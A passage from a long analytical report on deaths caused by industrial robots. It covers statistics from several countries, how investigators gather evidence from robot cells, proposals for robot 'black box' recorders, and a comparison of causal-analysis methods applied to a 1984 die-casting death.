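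Ohio's claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. In manufacturing, they dropped from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. The researchers plausibly suggest that new safety standards and better technology contributed, but they did not compare firms that followed the standards with firms that didn't, and they had no figures for how many robots Ohio's factories were using. The manufacturing comparison also ends in 2020, when the pandemic closed many plants for part of the year.

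The study classifies 76% of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but it counts applications such as assembly, welding and material handling as collaborative. The claims also go back to 2001, well before the standards for collaborative arms, which the study dates to 2012 and 2016. Many of the machines were presumably ordinary industrial robots with a worker loading parts, rather than the force-limited arms sold for work beside people.

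The Ohio claims data include only one death, but Layne found six robot deaths in the state. Some of the difference arises because the periods overlap only from 2001 to 2017. More of it may arise because the state system covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers, and firms with strong enough finances can insure themselves instead. Most of the deaths in Layne's study were at larger employers, which are probably the most able to self-insure. If so, the Ohio data are weakest for the car plants and other large factories where fatal accidents have been most common.

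### Japan, Germany, South Korea and Britain

In 1985, CDC cited early surveys of robot injuries in Japan and Sweden. In both countries, the largest share of injuries happened while people were programming or repairing the robot. Unauthorised entry into the robot's working area accounted for 11.2% of the injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden.

In the more recent Japanese study *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis*, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) similarly found that accidents most often happened when people entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection. They also found that Japan's safety regulations and industrial standards specified different protective measures. They proposed aligning the two and requiring manufacturers or integrators to tell users about the risks that remained after installation.

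This agrees with Layne's finding on maintenance, although the percentages aren't comparable. The early surveys covered non-fatal injuries and separated unauthorised entry from repair work, while Layne recorded whether a narrative mentioned maintenance at all. A worker who skips lockout to clear a jam could fall into either of the surveys' categories.

The German evidence that Suresh and colleagues cite links exposure to robots with a 4% decline in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% decline in disability. Robots can spare people heavy and dangerous work, but a count of robot-related deaths can't include people who weren't hurt because a robot did the lifting. Comparing the German result with the American deaths therefore doesn't show that German robots are safer.

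The two deaths in Goseong described earlier come from press reports, which don't show how often such accidents happen in South Korea. Suresh and colleagues list South Korea among six countries where researchers have studied robot-related deaths and injuries since 1987. To rank these countries, someone would have to search each country's records using the same method and the same definition of a robot, then divide each count by the number of robots in use there.

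Guinness World Records lists 77 robot-related accidents in the United Kingdom in 2005, but gives no source and doesn't explain what counted as an accident. Some authors have reported these as 77 deaths, which is almost certainly a mistake. That would mean robots killed nearly twice as many people in Britain in one year as Layne found in the United States in 26 years.

The same number appears in American research, which may cause further confusion. Suresh and colleagues cite a study by Sanders and colleagues that found 77 robot-related incidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Those incidents also mostly involved injuries rather than deaths, and they are unrelated to the British figure.

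### Deaths per 100,000 robots

A death rate needs the number of robots in use as well as the number of deaths. EHS Today's *OSHA, Trade Group Update Safety Guide for Working with Robots* cites an industry report from 2021 that put the number of industrial robots in US factories at more than 310,000. Layne's latest five-year period, 2013 to 2017, had nine deaths, or 1.8 a year. Dividing one by the other gives:

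1.8 ÷ 310,000 × 100,000 = 0.58 deaths per 100,000 robots a year

That is about one death a year for every 172,000 robots, or 0.6 per 100,000. The estimate is rough, mainly because the robots were counted several years after the deaths. If there were fewer robots in 2013 to 2017, as seems likely, the true rate was higher. As an illustration, an average of 200,000 robots would give a rate of 0.9 per 100,000.

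Chance also matters when there are so few deaths. If deaths occur independently and at a steady rate, a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of about four to 17 every five years. That is 0.27 to 1.1 deaths per 100,000 robots a year if there are 310,000 robots, and 0.41 to 1.7 if there are 200,000.

Seven of the 41 deaths Layne counted involved mobile machines such as driverless forklifts, which the factory count may not cover. Removing those deaths would lower the rate by about a sixth if they were spread evenly over the years, and adding any deaths his keyword search missed would raise it. Overall, a rate between 0.2 and 2 is reasonable for the mid-2010s, though a serious undercount could put it higher.

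The rate may have been higher when robots were new. CDC gave an estimate of 6,200 industrial robots in US workplaces in 1982. If that was roughly the average from 1979 to 1984, the two known deaths in those six years amount to 5.4 per 100,000 robots a year, or 2.7 if the 1979 machine was not a robot. But two deaths are compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.65 to 19, which overlaps with the later range. Choosing a period that begins and ends with a death also inflates the early rate. Other deaths may have gone unrecorded, though, because nobody systematically counted work deaths of this kind before CFOI.

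The period Layne studied, 1992 to 2017, provides better evidence that the death rate fell. Deaths stayed roughly level, while worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 a year in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If the number of robots in the United States also grew substantially, deaths per robot must have fallen. Layne is more likely to have missed deaths in the 1990s than in the 2010s because the early records are poorer, which strengthens this conclusion. In 2017, Dawn Castillo, the head of NIOSH's new robotics centre, said she suspected that deaths would increase as companies bought more robots and new types came into use. Layne's figures end that year, so they don't cover the years she was forecasting.

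These rates are per robot, so they can't be compared directly with the death rate for work in general, which is per worker. That rate was 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers in the United States in 2024, with 5,070 deaths in all, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024*. One technician may look after 20 robots, and a single robot may have several people working around it over three shifts. To find out how dangerous robots are to the people who service them, researchers would need to know how many people enter robot cells and how many hours they spend there.

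## Who investigates a robot death and what evidence they use

Colleagues are usually the first to reach a worker trapped by a robot, followed by firefighters, paramedics and police. Investigators from several organisations arrive later. They may work at the same time and interview the same witnesses, but their findings can differ without conflicting because they are answering different questions. For example, a company can break a safety rule without anyone committing a crime, and a coroner can find that a worker suffocated without knowing what made the robot's arm move.

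| Who investigates | Question | What usually becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Safety regulator | Did the employer break a rule? | Citations or a prosecution, sometimes with a short summary |
| Police and prosecutors | Did anyone commit a crime? | Charges, if they bring any |
| Coroner or medical examiner | How did the person die? | The cause of death, and in some countries a public hearing |
| Employer and insurer | What went wrong, and what does the insurance cover? | Very little, unless a lawsuit brings it out |
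| Prevention researchers such as FACE | What would prevent another death? | A detailed report without names |

### The American timetable

In the United States, an employer must report a work-related death to OSHA within eight hours of learning of it, if the worker dies within 30 days of the accident. If the worker is hospitalized, the employer has 24 hours to report the admission. The die-casting operator pinned in 1984 lived for five days, so under today's rules the first report could have come a day after the accident.

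An OSHA inspector examines the machine, interviews workers and asks for documents such as training records and lockout procedures. OSHA has six months from a violation to issue a citation, and it often uses most of that time. In October 2023, a machine that bends exhaust pipes crushed a 26-year-old at a car-parts factory in Franklin, Ohio. The following April, *Automotive Manufacturer Faces OSHA Penalties After Fatal Workplace Incident* (Yaniz, 2024) reported the ten resulting citations.

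Some states enforce workplace safety rules themselves. Under Michigan law, the state regulator, MIOSHA, has 90 days after an investigation ends to issue a citation, so a case like the death of Ronald Adams at Dundee can stay open for well over a year.

The citations issued after a death don't explain it, because inspectors have to deal with any violations they find, whether or not they are related to the death. After a robot killed a foreman in a press, a case described below, MIOSHA cited his employer for lacking an interlocked gate and lockout procedures, but also for having forklift drivers without permits and not keeping an injury log.

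OSHA also publishes short accident summaries. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) found 43 accidents under the keyword "robot", 29 of them fatal. The seven-sentence summary of the 2018 death during a test run, reproduced in The Machine Record, doesn't give the robot's model or operating mode.

Medical evidence is gathered separately from the safety investigation. In the 1984 case, the operator's family refused an autopsy, so the full extent of his injuries remained unknown. In the Dundee case, the World Socialist Web Site obtained Adams's autopsy report through a freedom-of-information request. According to White, it recorded 18 broken ribs and a crushed breastbone. About five weeks after the death, MIOSHA had refused the site's request for details of its own investigation (White, 2025, *Michigan safety agency denies information request as support grows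 for rank-and-file investigation*). The public therefore knows much more about how Adams died than about what the regulator has found.

### FACE and the staffing cuts of 2025

FACE, now short for Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation, investigates deaths but has no enforcement role. Its 1984 investigation began when the medical examiner notified the federal consumer-safety agency, which passed the case to NIOSH. An epidemiologist and two engineers visited the plant just over a month after the accident. They filmed the robots running and interviewed the foreman, the union president, the rescuers, the city dispatcher and the man who had found the victim.

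Much of the useful evidence came from simple measurements and co-workers' accounts. According to NIOSH, the team recorded two gaps beside the safety rail, 32 and 19 inches wide. A neighbouring worker had heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look, which helped establish how long the operator had been there. The operator had an air gun with him, so several colleagues thought he had gone in to clean scrap metal off the floor.

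Schoonover and colleagues explain that FACE investigations are voluntary and anonymous. Witnesses may speak more freely because their statements won't be used to fine the company, but an employer with something to hide can refuse to take part. In 2019, seven states ran their own programmes with NIOSH support. Washington's programme looks for robot cases by searching the state's injury data for keywords and reading state inspectors' reports.

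NIOSH's robotics research centre also uses the programme's findings. *Center for Occupational Robotics Research* (NIOSH, 2019) lists the Washington forklift investigation among the centre's achievements. In 2019, the centre's head also directed the Division of Safety Research, which had sent the FACE team in 1984.

In 2025, the US government sent layoff notices to as many as 90% of NIOSH's staff. It soon reinstated more than 300 people and restored several units, including the Division of Safety Research, according to Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report*. ASSP, an association of safety professionals, counts 328 people reinstated by mid-May. Bloomberg Government's *US Reverses Deep Cuts to Safety Agency, Reinstating Hundreds* (2026) reported that the government reinstated hundreds more in January 2026. Congress then gave NIOSH $366.8 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to UCSF's *Victory!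 NIOSH Staff Reinstated!*.

Not all of NIOSH's staff came back. ISHN reported that 233 employees, about 22% of the total, had left within a year. AIHA's *Preserve NIOSH* (2026), a lobbying paper from an occupational-health association, said in February that many programmes were short-staffed and that NIOSH was still assessing what it could do. None of these figures covers FACE or the robotics centre separately.

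NIOSH still describes the centre as active on its web page, but this is weak evidence because the page also lists contributing to an updated American robot safety standard as future work, and the new edition came out in 2025. Both programmes appear to have survived, but it is unclear how many investigations they can still carry out.

### South Korea, Germany and Britain

South Korea's labour ministry can order work to stop at the start of an investigation, whereas OSHA has to ask a federal court for such an order and can do so only when the danger is imminent. After the death at the Ottogi SF plant in Goseong in September 2026, the ministry stopped work at the scene and looked for breaches of the country's workplace safety law and of a separate law on serious accidents. Police looked into possible negligence.

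A work-stop order protects other workers and helps preserve evidence, so its timing matters. 이 and the news site inews24 date the order to 25 September, the day the man died and four days after the accident. Another report dates it to the day of the accident. If the later date is right, the plant could have run, repaired or reprogrammed the robot during those four days. Ottogi said on 28 September that the first round of both inquiries was over, and by 30 September regional news had reported the ministry's finding that nobody had used lockout.

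Investigators can also search a company for evidence it hasn't volunteered. In June 2026, a conveyor at a food factory in Yongin critically injured a worker. Fifteen days later, 22 police and labour officials searched the site, according to 세계일보. They took work plans, safety documents, electronic data and the measures the company had drawn up after earlier accidents, which could show whether managers already knew about the danger.

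The ministry's annual statistics list industrial robots as a cause of death. 세계일보's *‘로봇 직원’ 때문에… 年 2.4명꼴 목숨 잃었다* counted 26 such deaths in these statistics from 2014 to 2024. About 60% of the fatal accidents happened during repairs, inspections and similar work, and in about 83% of those, or roughly half of all the deaths, nobody had stopped the robot.

However, statistics don't correct mistaken accounts of individual deaths. The same article repeats the theory that a robot in Goseong mistook a man for a box in 2023, though a police official had rejected that theory within two days. It also dates the death to July instead of November. A published investigation report would have given the reporters a better source.

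In Germany, state labour inspectors share the investigation with inspectors from the statutory accident insurers. The insurers pay benefits to the worker's family and also issue safety rules, so they can apply what they learn from a claim directly to prevention. The public prosecutor examines any death that may not be natural. The insurers' umbrella organisation publishes statistics on fatal accidents, but the files on individual cases are generally not public unless there is a trial.

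British employers must report a work death without delay. In England and Wales, the police lead at first if manslaughter is a possibility, with help from the regulator, usually the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The HSE normally takes over if the police stop investigating manslaughter. A coroner then holds a public inquest, usually with a jury, to establish who died and when, where and how. The inquest can't decide who is legally liable. If the evidence suggests that others could die in the same way, the coroner must write to whoever can act to prevent it, and the chief coroner's office normally publishes the letter and the reply. Scotland holds fatal accident inquiries before a sheriff instead of inquests.

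Winfield and colleagues doubt that the HSE has the expertise to investigate robot accidents. They are concerned with robots in care homes, and their doubt applies less to fenced factory machines, which inspectors have dealt with for decades.

### Evidence in the cell

Investigators need to know what state the cell was in when the arm moved. Many cells have a safety controller, a separate computer that monitors the gates, light curtains and stop buttons and can stop the robot. It may keep its own log in addition to the robot controller's. The contents of these logs depend on the manufacturer and on how the integrator set them up.

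| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robot controller's log | Faults, changes of mode, and when the program stopped and started | New entries may overwrite old ones |
| Safety controller's log | Which gate, curtain or button changed state, and when | It records a bypassed gate as closed |
| Mode switch, keys and padlocks | Whether the robot was in automatic and whether anyone had locked it out | Rescuers often change them |
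| Program and its version | What the robot was waiting for and where it would move next | Someone may alter the program before investigators copy it |
| Position of the arm | Which step of the program it had reached | Freeing the victim usually changes it |
| Video | Where people stood and what they did | Machines and stacked goods block the view |
| Witnesses | Why the worker went in and who restarted the robot | Often nobody saw the arm move |

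The sources are most useful in combination. The police and Ottogi give times for the Goseong accident that are 14 minutes apart. A log entry for the restart would settle the time if the controller's clock was right, so investigators should compare the clocks in the robot, the safety controller and the cameras before anyone resets them. The entry wouldn't show who pressed the button or whether that person looked inside first.

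In Michigan State University's *Case 135*, most of the evidence comes from keys and switches. A 46-year-old foreman had gone into a cell to clean sensors that signaled the robot when a part was ready to come out of a press. Before opening the cell's gate, a worker was supposed to take a key out of the robot's control panel, which put the robot in manual mode. But the system was faulty, and the gate opened without this step.

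The robot was still in automatic mode when the foreman cleaned the sensors and moved a connector. The arm then came forward, struck him in the back and pinned him in the open press. The gate was faulty, but a working one wouldn't have stopped him because he had entered at the end of the control panel, where there was no barrier.

### What the rescue changes

Moving the robot in that cell required a teach pendant and a code, and the foreman was the only person on the shift who knew the code. A colleague switched the robot to manual at the control panel, and someone from another shift then had to come in and back the arm away. An inspector looking only at the machine would then have found a robot in manual mode with its arm clear of the press. The inspector could have learned only from witnesses or a log that the robot had been in automatic mode.

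A rescue can also preserve evidence by chance. In Michigan State University's *Case 318*, the death at the storage rack, coworkers couldn't move the robot, so they unbolted the rack from the floor and pulled it away. This left the arm roughly where it had stopped, and investigators could in principle match that position to a step in the program.

Switching the power off and on can erase information that the controller holds only while running, such as the state of each input and the instruction the program had reached. The restart may also add entries to a log with limited space. In Nebraska, coworkers had to switch the main controls off and on to raise the platform that had crushed the young operator.

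Evidence may also have been lost at Dundee. White wrote in April 2026 that the control boards had since been restarted and that the data showing what set off the gantry "may be gone". He also wrote that no one from Stellantis, the union or MIOSHA had contacted the contractors from Fives Cinetic who programmed the machine. A worker told the World Socialist Web Site that the plant had replaced the gantry arm right away. Neither MIOSHA nor Stellantis has confirmed any of this. Many controllers keep their fault history in permanent memory, so the restart may not have erased it.

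Freeing the worker has to come first, but a bystander can photograph the control panel and the pendant's screen in a few seconds, and rescuers can tell investigators what they touched. After the rescue, locking out the cell makes it safe to examine but may clear the controller's memory. If the logs can be read from outside the fence, someone should copy them before cutting the power.

### A flight recorder for robots

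In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield and colleagues developed the idea in their 2020 paper. They call the device an ethical black box because they think it would be unethical not to have one. It would record what the robot's sensors detect, what the controller tells the motors to do, where the joints actually move and, ideally, the reason for each decision. Data would flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder couldn't affect the robot's behaviour.

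The proposal concerns social robots, meaning robots that work among the public or in people's homes. It sets out a structured inquiry in which a team gathers evidence, establishes the facts, uses a formal method to link causes to effects, and recommends changes. The team would include an independent lead investigator, two independent experts, a senior manager from the site and a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer.

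The 2020 paper applies this to an invented case in which an elderly woman called Rose falls at home and her robot doesn't raise the alarm. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors and that its camera data were faulty, probably because a cleaner had been wiping it with disinfectant. The example explains the method clearly, but it can't show that the method works, because the data are invented too.

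*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for a recorder of the robot's operation. Each record must have a time and a checksum, a number calculated from the contents to detect errors. But motor commands, sensor readings and decisions are all optional, so a recorder could meet the standard and contain almost nothing of use. The checksum can detect accidental damage, but someone who deliberately altered a record could calculate a new one.

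When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest records. The draft gives an example with 400 records, which at one record a second would cover the last 6 minutes and 40 seconds. Aircraft recorders hold 17 to 25 hours. The die-casting operator in 1984 may have been pinned for about 15 minutes before anyone found him, so a 400-record recorder running at that rate would have overwritten its records of the accident unless something had stopped the recording.

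### The mock accident in Bristol

The researchers then staged a series of mock accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one from February 2024. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker called Paul wore a powered exoskeleton, a frame that helps the arms lift. In the story, Paul got into a scuffle with a colleague, who fell. Later, while Paul was working alone, the exoskeleton froze and a box hit him in the face. Two investigators who didn't know the script interviewed the people involved and read the recorder's data.

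The investigators never established whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't. But they couldn't be confident, because a fault the organisers hadn't planned had kept the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors that day. They were much surer about the second accident, because every reading had dropped to zero when Paul fell. They correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, which the organisers had arranged.

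The paper calls this evidence "clear and unambiguous", but the discussion afterwards revealed that a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The researchers therefore recommended adding a regular signal to confirm that the robot was powered up and working. The investigators found the data hard to read and wanted software to plot or replay them. They thought they might have asked better questions if they had read the log before the interviews, but warned that a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

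The test was not fully independent. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, co-wrote the 2020 proposal, and a co-author of the 2024 paper played the manufacturer's expert. No second team investigated without the recorder for comparison, so it is hard to say how much the data helped.

An industrial version would need much more work. The exoskeleton's recorder took readings once a second, and an arm moving at 2 metres per second could hit someone and stop between two readings. A recorder inside the robot would also miss what the gate, the press and the neighbouring machines were doing unless it received their signals. Video and sound would help investigators answer more questions, but they would also record people at work all day. Employers would need to limit who could see the recordings and for what purpose, or workers could reasonably regard the recorder as surveillance.

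No rule in force in October 2026 appears to require such a recorder on industrial robots in the United States, Britain or the European Union. The EU's new machinery regulation comes closest, but it doesn't apply until January 2027. It will require machines to keep a log of safety-software versions and interventions for five years. Machines whose behaviour changes through learning, unlike conventional robots, will also have to keep data on safety-related decisions for one year. The regulation limits the use of both sets of data to showing that a machine meets the rules.

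### How air-accident investigators differ

A recorder is only part of what makes air-accident investigation effective. Britain set up the first national agency for these investigations in 1915, and an international convention now governs them. Winfield and colleagues stress that the investigators keep their work separate from assigning blame. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence but can't fine anyone, and US law bars its reports from lawsuits for damages.

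No American body both investigates robot deaths solely for prevention and has the power to compel evidence. OSHA can demand documents and testimony, but it uses them to enforce rules, which gives a worker who bypassed a gate a reason to keep quiet. The Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) program investigates only for prevention, but it depends on the employer's cooperation, and its investigators may arrive a month later, after rescuers and repair crews have changed the scene.

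The investigation team that Winfield and colleagues propose would be less independent than it could be, because two of its five members would come from the site and the manufacturer, the organisations most likely to be at fault. Air-accident investigators also need the manufacturer's engineers to interpret the data, but in the United States those engineers only help establish the facts and take no part in the National Transportation Safety Board's analysis. A robot inquiry could adopt the same rule.

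Winfield and colleagues want existing regulators to set up specialist branches, rather than have a separate agency for robot deaths, which would have little to do in a country with one or two a year. They also want regulators to record near misses as well as injuries. In aviation, airlines conduct most investigations themselves. Their safety departments, which are kept separate from discipline, examine hundreds or thousands of minor incidents a year. Factories also have near misses to learn from. According to Novosti, a worker at Dundee reported a test-mode movement two days before Adams died.

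## How investigators decide what caused the death

After gathering the evidence, investigators have to decide which facts to call causes. The death of the die-casting operator in Michigan in July 1984 is useful for comparing how they do this. The accident was simple, and NIOSH researchers described it in four publications between September 1984 and 1986, but they did not always give the same explanation.

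### What happened at the die-casting plant

The plant employed about 280 people and ran 24 die-casting machines day and night. It had put robots on two of the machines in the two years before the accident. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports that the company had bought a used robot to automate its production. The robot's cycle had 27 steps, including dipping each casting in a tank to cool it, and took about a minute.

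The safety rail left a 32-inch gap at one end and a 19-inch gap at the other. The steel pole behind the robot was also a safeguard, meant to block the arm if it moved erratically.

The operator was 34 and had worked in die casting for 15 years. On 1 July, 20 days before the accident, he had finished the robot manufacturer's one-week course, which taught him not to go near the robot while it was running. His colleagues considered him one of the best operators in the plant, but they had seen him inside the rail with the robot running and had warned him about it.

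On Saturday 21 July he went in again, taking an air gun, probably to blow scrap metal off the floor. CDC noted that another employee usually did that job, with the robot on hold. The robot pinned him against the pole by the chest, and the man at the next workstation found him after hearing the air hose hiss. Colleagues failed several times to move the robot with its teach pendant. The director of manufacturing then freed him with a pendant from another robot and began resuscitation.

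He died five days later of brain damage caused by the cardiac arrest. The medical examiner found no outward signs of crushing, and the X-rays were clear. He seems to have died from the prolonged pressure on his chest rather than from an especially hard blow.

### Four explanations from the same researchers

The four publications all rest on one two-day visit to the plant in August 1984.

| Publication | Explanation of the death | Advice about poles |
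|---|---|---|
| Investigation report, September 1984 | The major factor "may have been the behavior of the victim" | Be aware that a pole can create a place where the robot traps someone |
| Safety alert, December 1984 | Workers fail to recognise all the hazards of robots | Put a barrier between the robot and the pole where appropriate |
| Federal health bulletin, March 1985 | The operator was overconfident, the rail did little to stop deliberate entry, and nobody seemed to have recognised the danger from the pole | Plan clearances in advance and shield workers from such places |
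| Journal article, 1986 | The major factor may have been the victim's behaviour | Do not use such poles |

The first publication blamed the man, and the last repeats its explanation almost word for word. The last is also the most critical of the pole. In it, Sanderson and colleagues wrote that neither the victim nor the management had seen the danger, and that a safety device had itself created a lethal trap.

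Few of the facts changed between publications. The operator's decision is harder to defend given the new detail that someone else usually cleaned the floor, with the robot on hold. Another new detail, that the managers had overlooked the trap, makes the plant's layout harder to defend as well.

The purpose of each publication probably explains more. NIOSH addressed its alert to managers, equipment designers, safety inspectors and the editors of trade journals. These readers could put up fences and move poles but had no control over one man's conduct, so the alert calls the death "preventable" and doesn't single out his behaviour as the major factor.

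All four publications, including the September report, recommend design changes ahead of training and supervision. NIOSH thought the operator's behaviour might have been the main cause but still recommended fences first. The best way to prevent another death may not be to address the main cause of the last one.

### Removing one condition at a time

The simplest way to test whether a condition was a cause of the death is to ask whether the victim would have lived without it. Courts also use a version of this test, with further rules about responsibility.

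| Condition removed | Would he have lived? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| He enters while the robot is running | Yes | The robot couldn't have reached him outside |
| The two gaps beside the rail | Uncertain | He could have climbed over or through the rail |
| The low rail, replaced by a fence of the same length | Uncertain | He could have walked through a gap |
| The rail and the gaps, replaced by a complete fence | Probably | He would have had to climb the fence or open the gate, which would have stopped the robot |
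| The pole | Probably | The robot might have knocked him over, but would have had nothing there to pin him against |
| The robot's continued pushing after it stalled | Probably | The length of the pressure seems to have killed him |
| The delay before anyone found him | Possibly | Colleagues might have freed him before his heart stopped |

The second and third rows show a well-known weakness of the test. Nobody knows whether the operator climbed the rail or walked round it. If either route was open to him, closing only one would not have saved him, so neither the gaps nor the low rail counts as a cause when the analyst removes them one at a time. They count as a cause only when the analyst removes both together. The company removed both after the accident by putting up a chain-link fence that also covered the gaps.

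The test also depends on what replaces the missing condition. Removing the pole would have eliminated the trap, but also the protection against an erratic arm. A designer would need to provide that protection another way, such as with mechanical stops on the robot's joints.

Several conditions pass the test, including many useless ones. For example, he would also have lived if the company had never bought the robot. The test provides no ranking, so investigators need a further standard to pick out a main cause, and people tend to choose whatever departed from the normal course of things. At this plant the rail and the pole were there every day, and going in was against the rules. This may be why his behaviour stood out to the researchers in 1984. Someone used to fully fenced robots would see the rail as the departure.

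### A fault tree

A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could have produced it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the technique in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of American missiles. Where an event needs all of the events below it, the analyst joins them with an AND gate. Where any one of them would be enough, the analyst uses an OR gate. A small tree for this death could look like this:

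- The operator dies of prolonged pressure on his chest (AND)
  - The robot pins him against the pole (AND)
    - He gets into the robot's work envelope (OR)
      - He climbs over or through the rail
      - He walks through the 32-inch gap
      - He walks through the 19-inch gap
    - The robot is running automatically
    - No sensor detects him
    - The pole is close enough to the robot's back end to trap him
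  - The pressure lasts long enough to stop his heart (AND)
    - The robot keeps pushing after it stalls
    - Nobody frees him in time (OR)
      - Nobody notices him for several minutes
      - Rescuers can't move the robot quickly

The OR gate above the three entry routes shows that any one of them is enough to let a person in. This addresses the problem of the rail and the gaps, because closing one route still leaves two open.

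A minimal cut set is a set of events that together are enough to cause the accident, with none that could be left out. Each one here contains one way in, one reason for the late rescue, and the four other events at the ends of the branches: the robot running, the missing sensor, the pole and the continued pushing. With three ways in and two reasons for the delay, there are six minimal cut sets of six events each. All six include the last four events, so removing any one of those four prevents the death as the tree describes it, whichever way the man went in.

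A tree can also carry probabilities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in a given month there is a 2% chance of someone climbing the rail, a 5% chance of someone using the wide gap and a 3% chance of someone using the narrow one. If the three are independent, the chance that somebody gets in is:

1 − (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97) = 0.097, or 9.7%

Closing the wide gap appears to cut this roughly in half:

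1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 0.049, or 4.9%

But the three are not independent. A man who wants to clean the floor and finds one gap closed will probably use the other, so the real improvement would be smaller. Fault trees work best for parts that fail by chance, such as valves and relays, and are poorly suited to deliberate entry. The calculation for the pole doesn't have this problem, because removing the pole gives an event in every cut set a probability of zero, however many people go in.

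Different analysts would leave different things out of the tree. "He climbs over or through the rail" is an end point in the version above, but another analyst could continue below it with the scrap on the floor, an air hose long enough to reach it, and the man's belief that the spot was safe. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats this kind of choice as a weakness of explaining accidents through chains of events. Investigators have to decide where to stop, and whatever they stop at then looks like the origin of the accident. Conditions such as the plant's six-day weeks are hard to place in a tree because they make many events slightly more likely without being necessary to any of them.

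### The Haddon matrix

William Haddon, a physician who ran US federal road safety in the late 1960s, wanted people to consider more than the mistakes a driver makes before a car crash. With a better car or a faster ambulance, people may survive a crash even if the driver was at fault. Haddon arranged the possible factors in a grid, with one row for each phase of the crash.

| | Person | Machine | Surroundings |
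|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Recently trained; had gone in before despite warnings | Running automatically, with no sensor for people | A rail with two gaps; scrap on the floor; an air hose that reached it; six-day weeks |
| During | Standing between the robot's back end and the pole, apparently in the belief that it was safe | Swung into him, stalled and kept pushing | A fixed pole that left him no room to move away |
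| After | Pinned by the chest and probably unable to call for help | Didn't move when colleagues tried the first pendant | No view of him from the next workstation; emergency crews arrived soon after the rescue |

The operator's decision to enter the robot's work area takes up part of one of the matrix's nine cells. The cells aren't weighted, so this doesn't mean the decision was one ninth of the cause, but the matrix makes it harder for investigators to stop at that decision.

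The bottom row of the matrix adds the most. None of the three factors in the 1985 bulletin concerns the rescue, and the September 1984 report makes no recommendation about finding or freeing a trapped worker. Yet the man seems to have died because the pressure lasted so long. If somebody had seen him straight away and known how to back the robot off, he might have survived.

It is uncertain how long the robot pinned him. The hissing may have started while he was still cleaning, so he may have been pinned for less than the 10 to 15 minutes his neighbour remembered. NIOSH also did not record how long his colleagues struggled with the first pendant, and his heart may already have stopped by then.

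The later publications offer some remedies for these phases. In its alert, NIOSH recommended that when someone has to work within a robot's reach, a second person should be present to switch it off. This would not have helped a man who went in alone against the rules. Sanderson and colleagues proposed two measures that might have helped him: workstations laid out so that colleagues can see one another and recognise an emergency, and software that reverses the robot when it meets an unexpected obstruction. One American manufacturer had already developed such a system. Of the measures in the four publications, only the reversing software could have saved him after every other precaution had failed.

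### CAST

Leveson developed the investigation method Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) from an accident model she proposed in 2004. Her paper on the model called for going beyond blame and learning about organisational as well as technical factors. In this model, people and organisations at several levels have to control safety, and an accident means that their controls were inadequate, even if no component broke.

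The course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* describe the procedure and apply it to a plane crash in 2006 at Lexington, Kentucky. The analysis, by a pilot from the same airline, went roughly like this:

1. Name the hazard and the rule that should have prevented it. Here the rule was that the system must keep aircraft off the wrong runway.
2. Look at the physical events. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The crew had taken off from a runway that was too short.
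3. Look at the people in direct control. The pilots believed they were on runway 22 when they were on runway 26. It was dark, the two runways looked alike from where they stood, and building work had made their airport chart inaccurate.
4. Move up to whoever controlled or informed those people, and repeat the exercise. The airline had received a notice about the changes by fax but hadn't passed it on with the flight papers. The airport authority thought that following federal guidelines was enough, and its last three inspections had found full compliance.

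At each level, the analyst records what the people there were responsible for, what they did that was unsafe, the circumstances, and what they wrongly believed. The analyst is told to assume that nobody came to work to do a bad job, and to find out why people's actions made sense to them.

For the die-casting plant, the rule would be that nobody may be within reach of any part of the robot while it runs automatically. Nothing in the four publications suggests that a component failed before the robot pinned the man. The table shows what the levels above the machine could look like, although its last column is partly inference.

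| Level | What was unsafe | Why it may have seemed adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | He went in while the robot was running | He had done it before without harm, and apparently thought the area behind the arm was safe |
| Colleagues and supervisors | Warnings were the only known response to his earlier entries | He was skilled, and nothing had happened |
| Plant management | It relied on a rail with gaps and had a pole behind the robot | There was an interlocked gate and a training course, and the pole was supposed to make the robot safer |
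| Robot manufacturer | Its course didn't leave him aware of the danger at the back end | It had told him never to go in, which would have covered every danger if he had obeyed |
| Standards writers | The American robot safety standard was still a draft | Robots were few, and NIOSH knew of no earlier American death |

Read from the bottom up, the table shows people at one level relying on those at the next. The rule against entry was the main protection, and the rail was mostly a reminder of it. According to Sanderson and colleagues' summary of the 1984 draft standard, railings, ropes and lines on the floor are warnings that don't prevent entry, and a more dangerous robot may need a six-foot fence with an interlocked gate. The plant needed a barrier but had only a warning, and the only person in a position to compensate for that was the operator, who trusted his own judgement.

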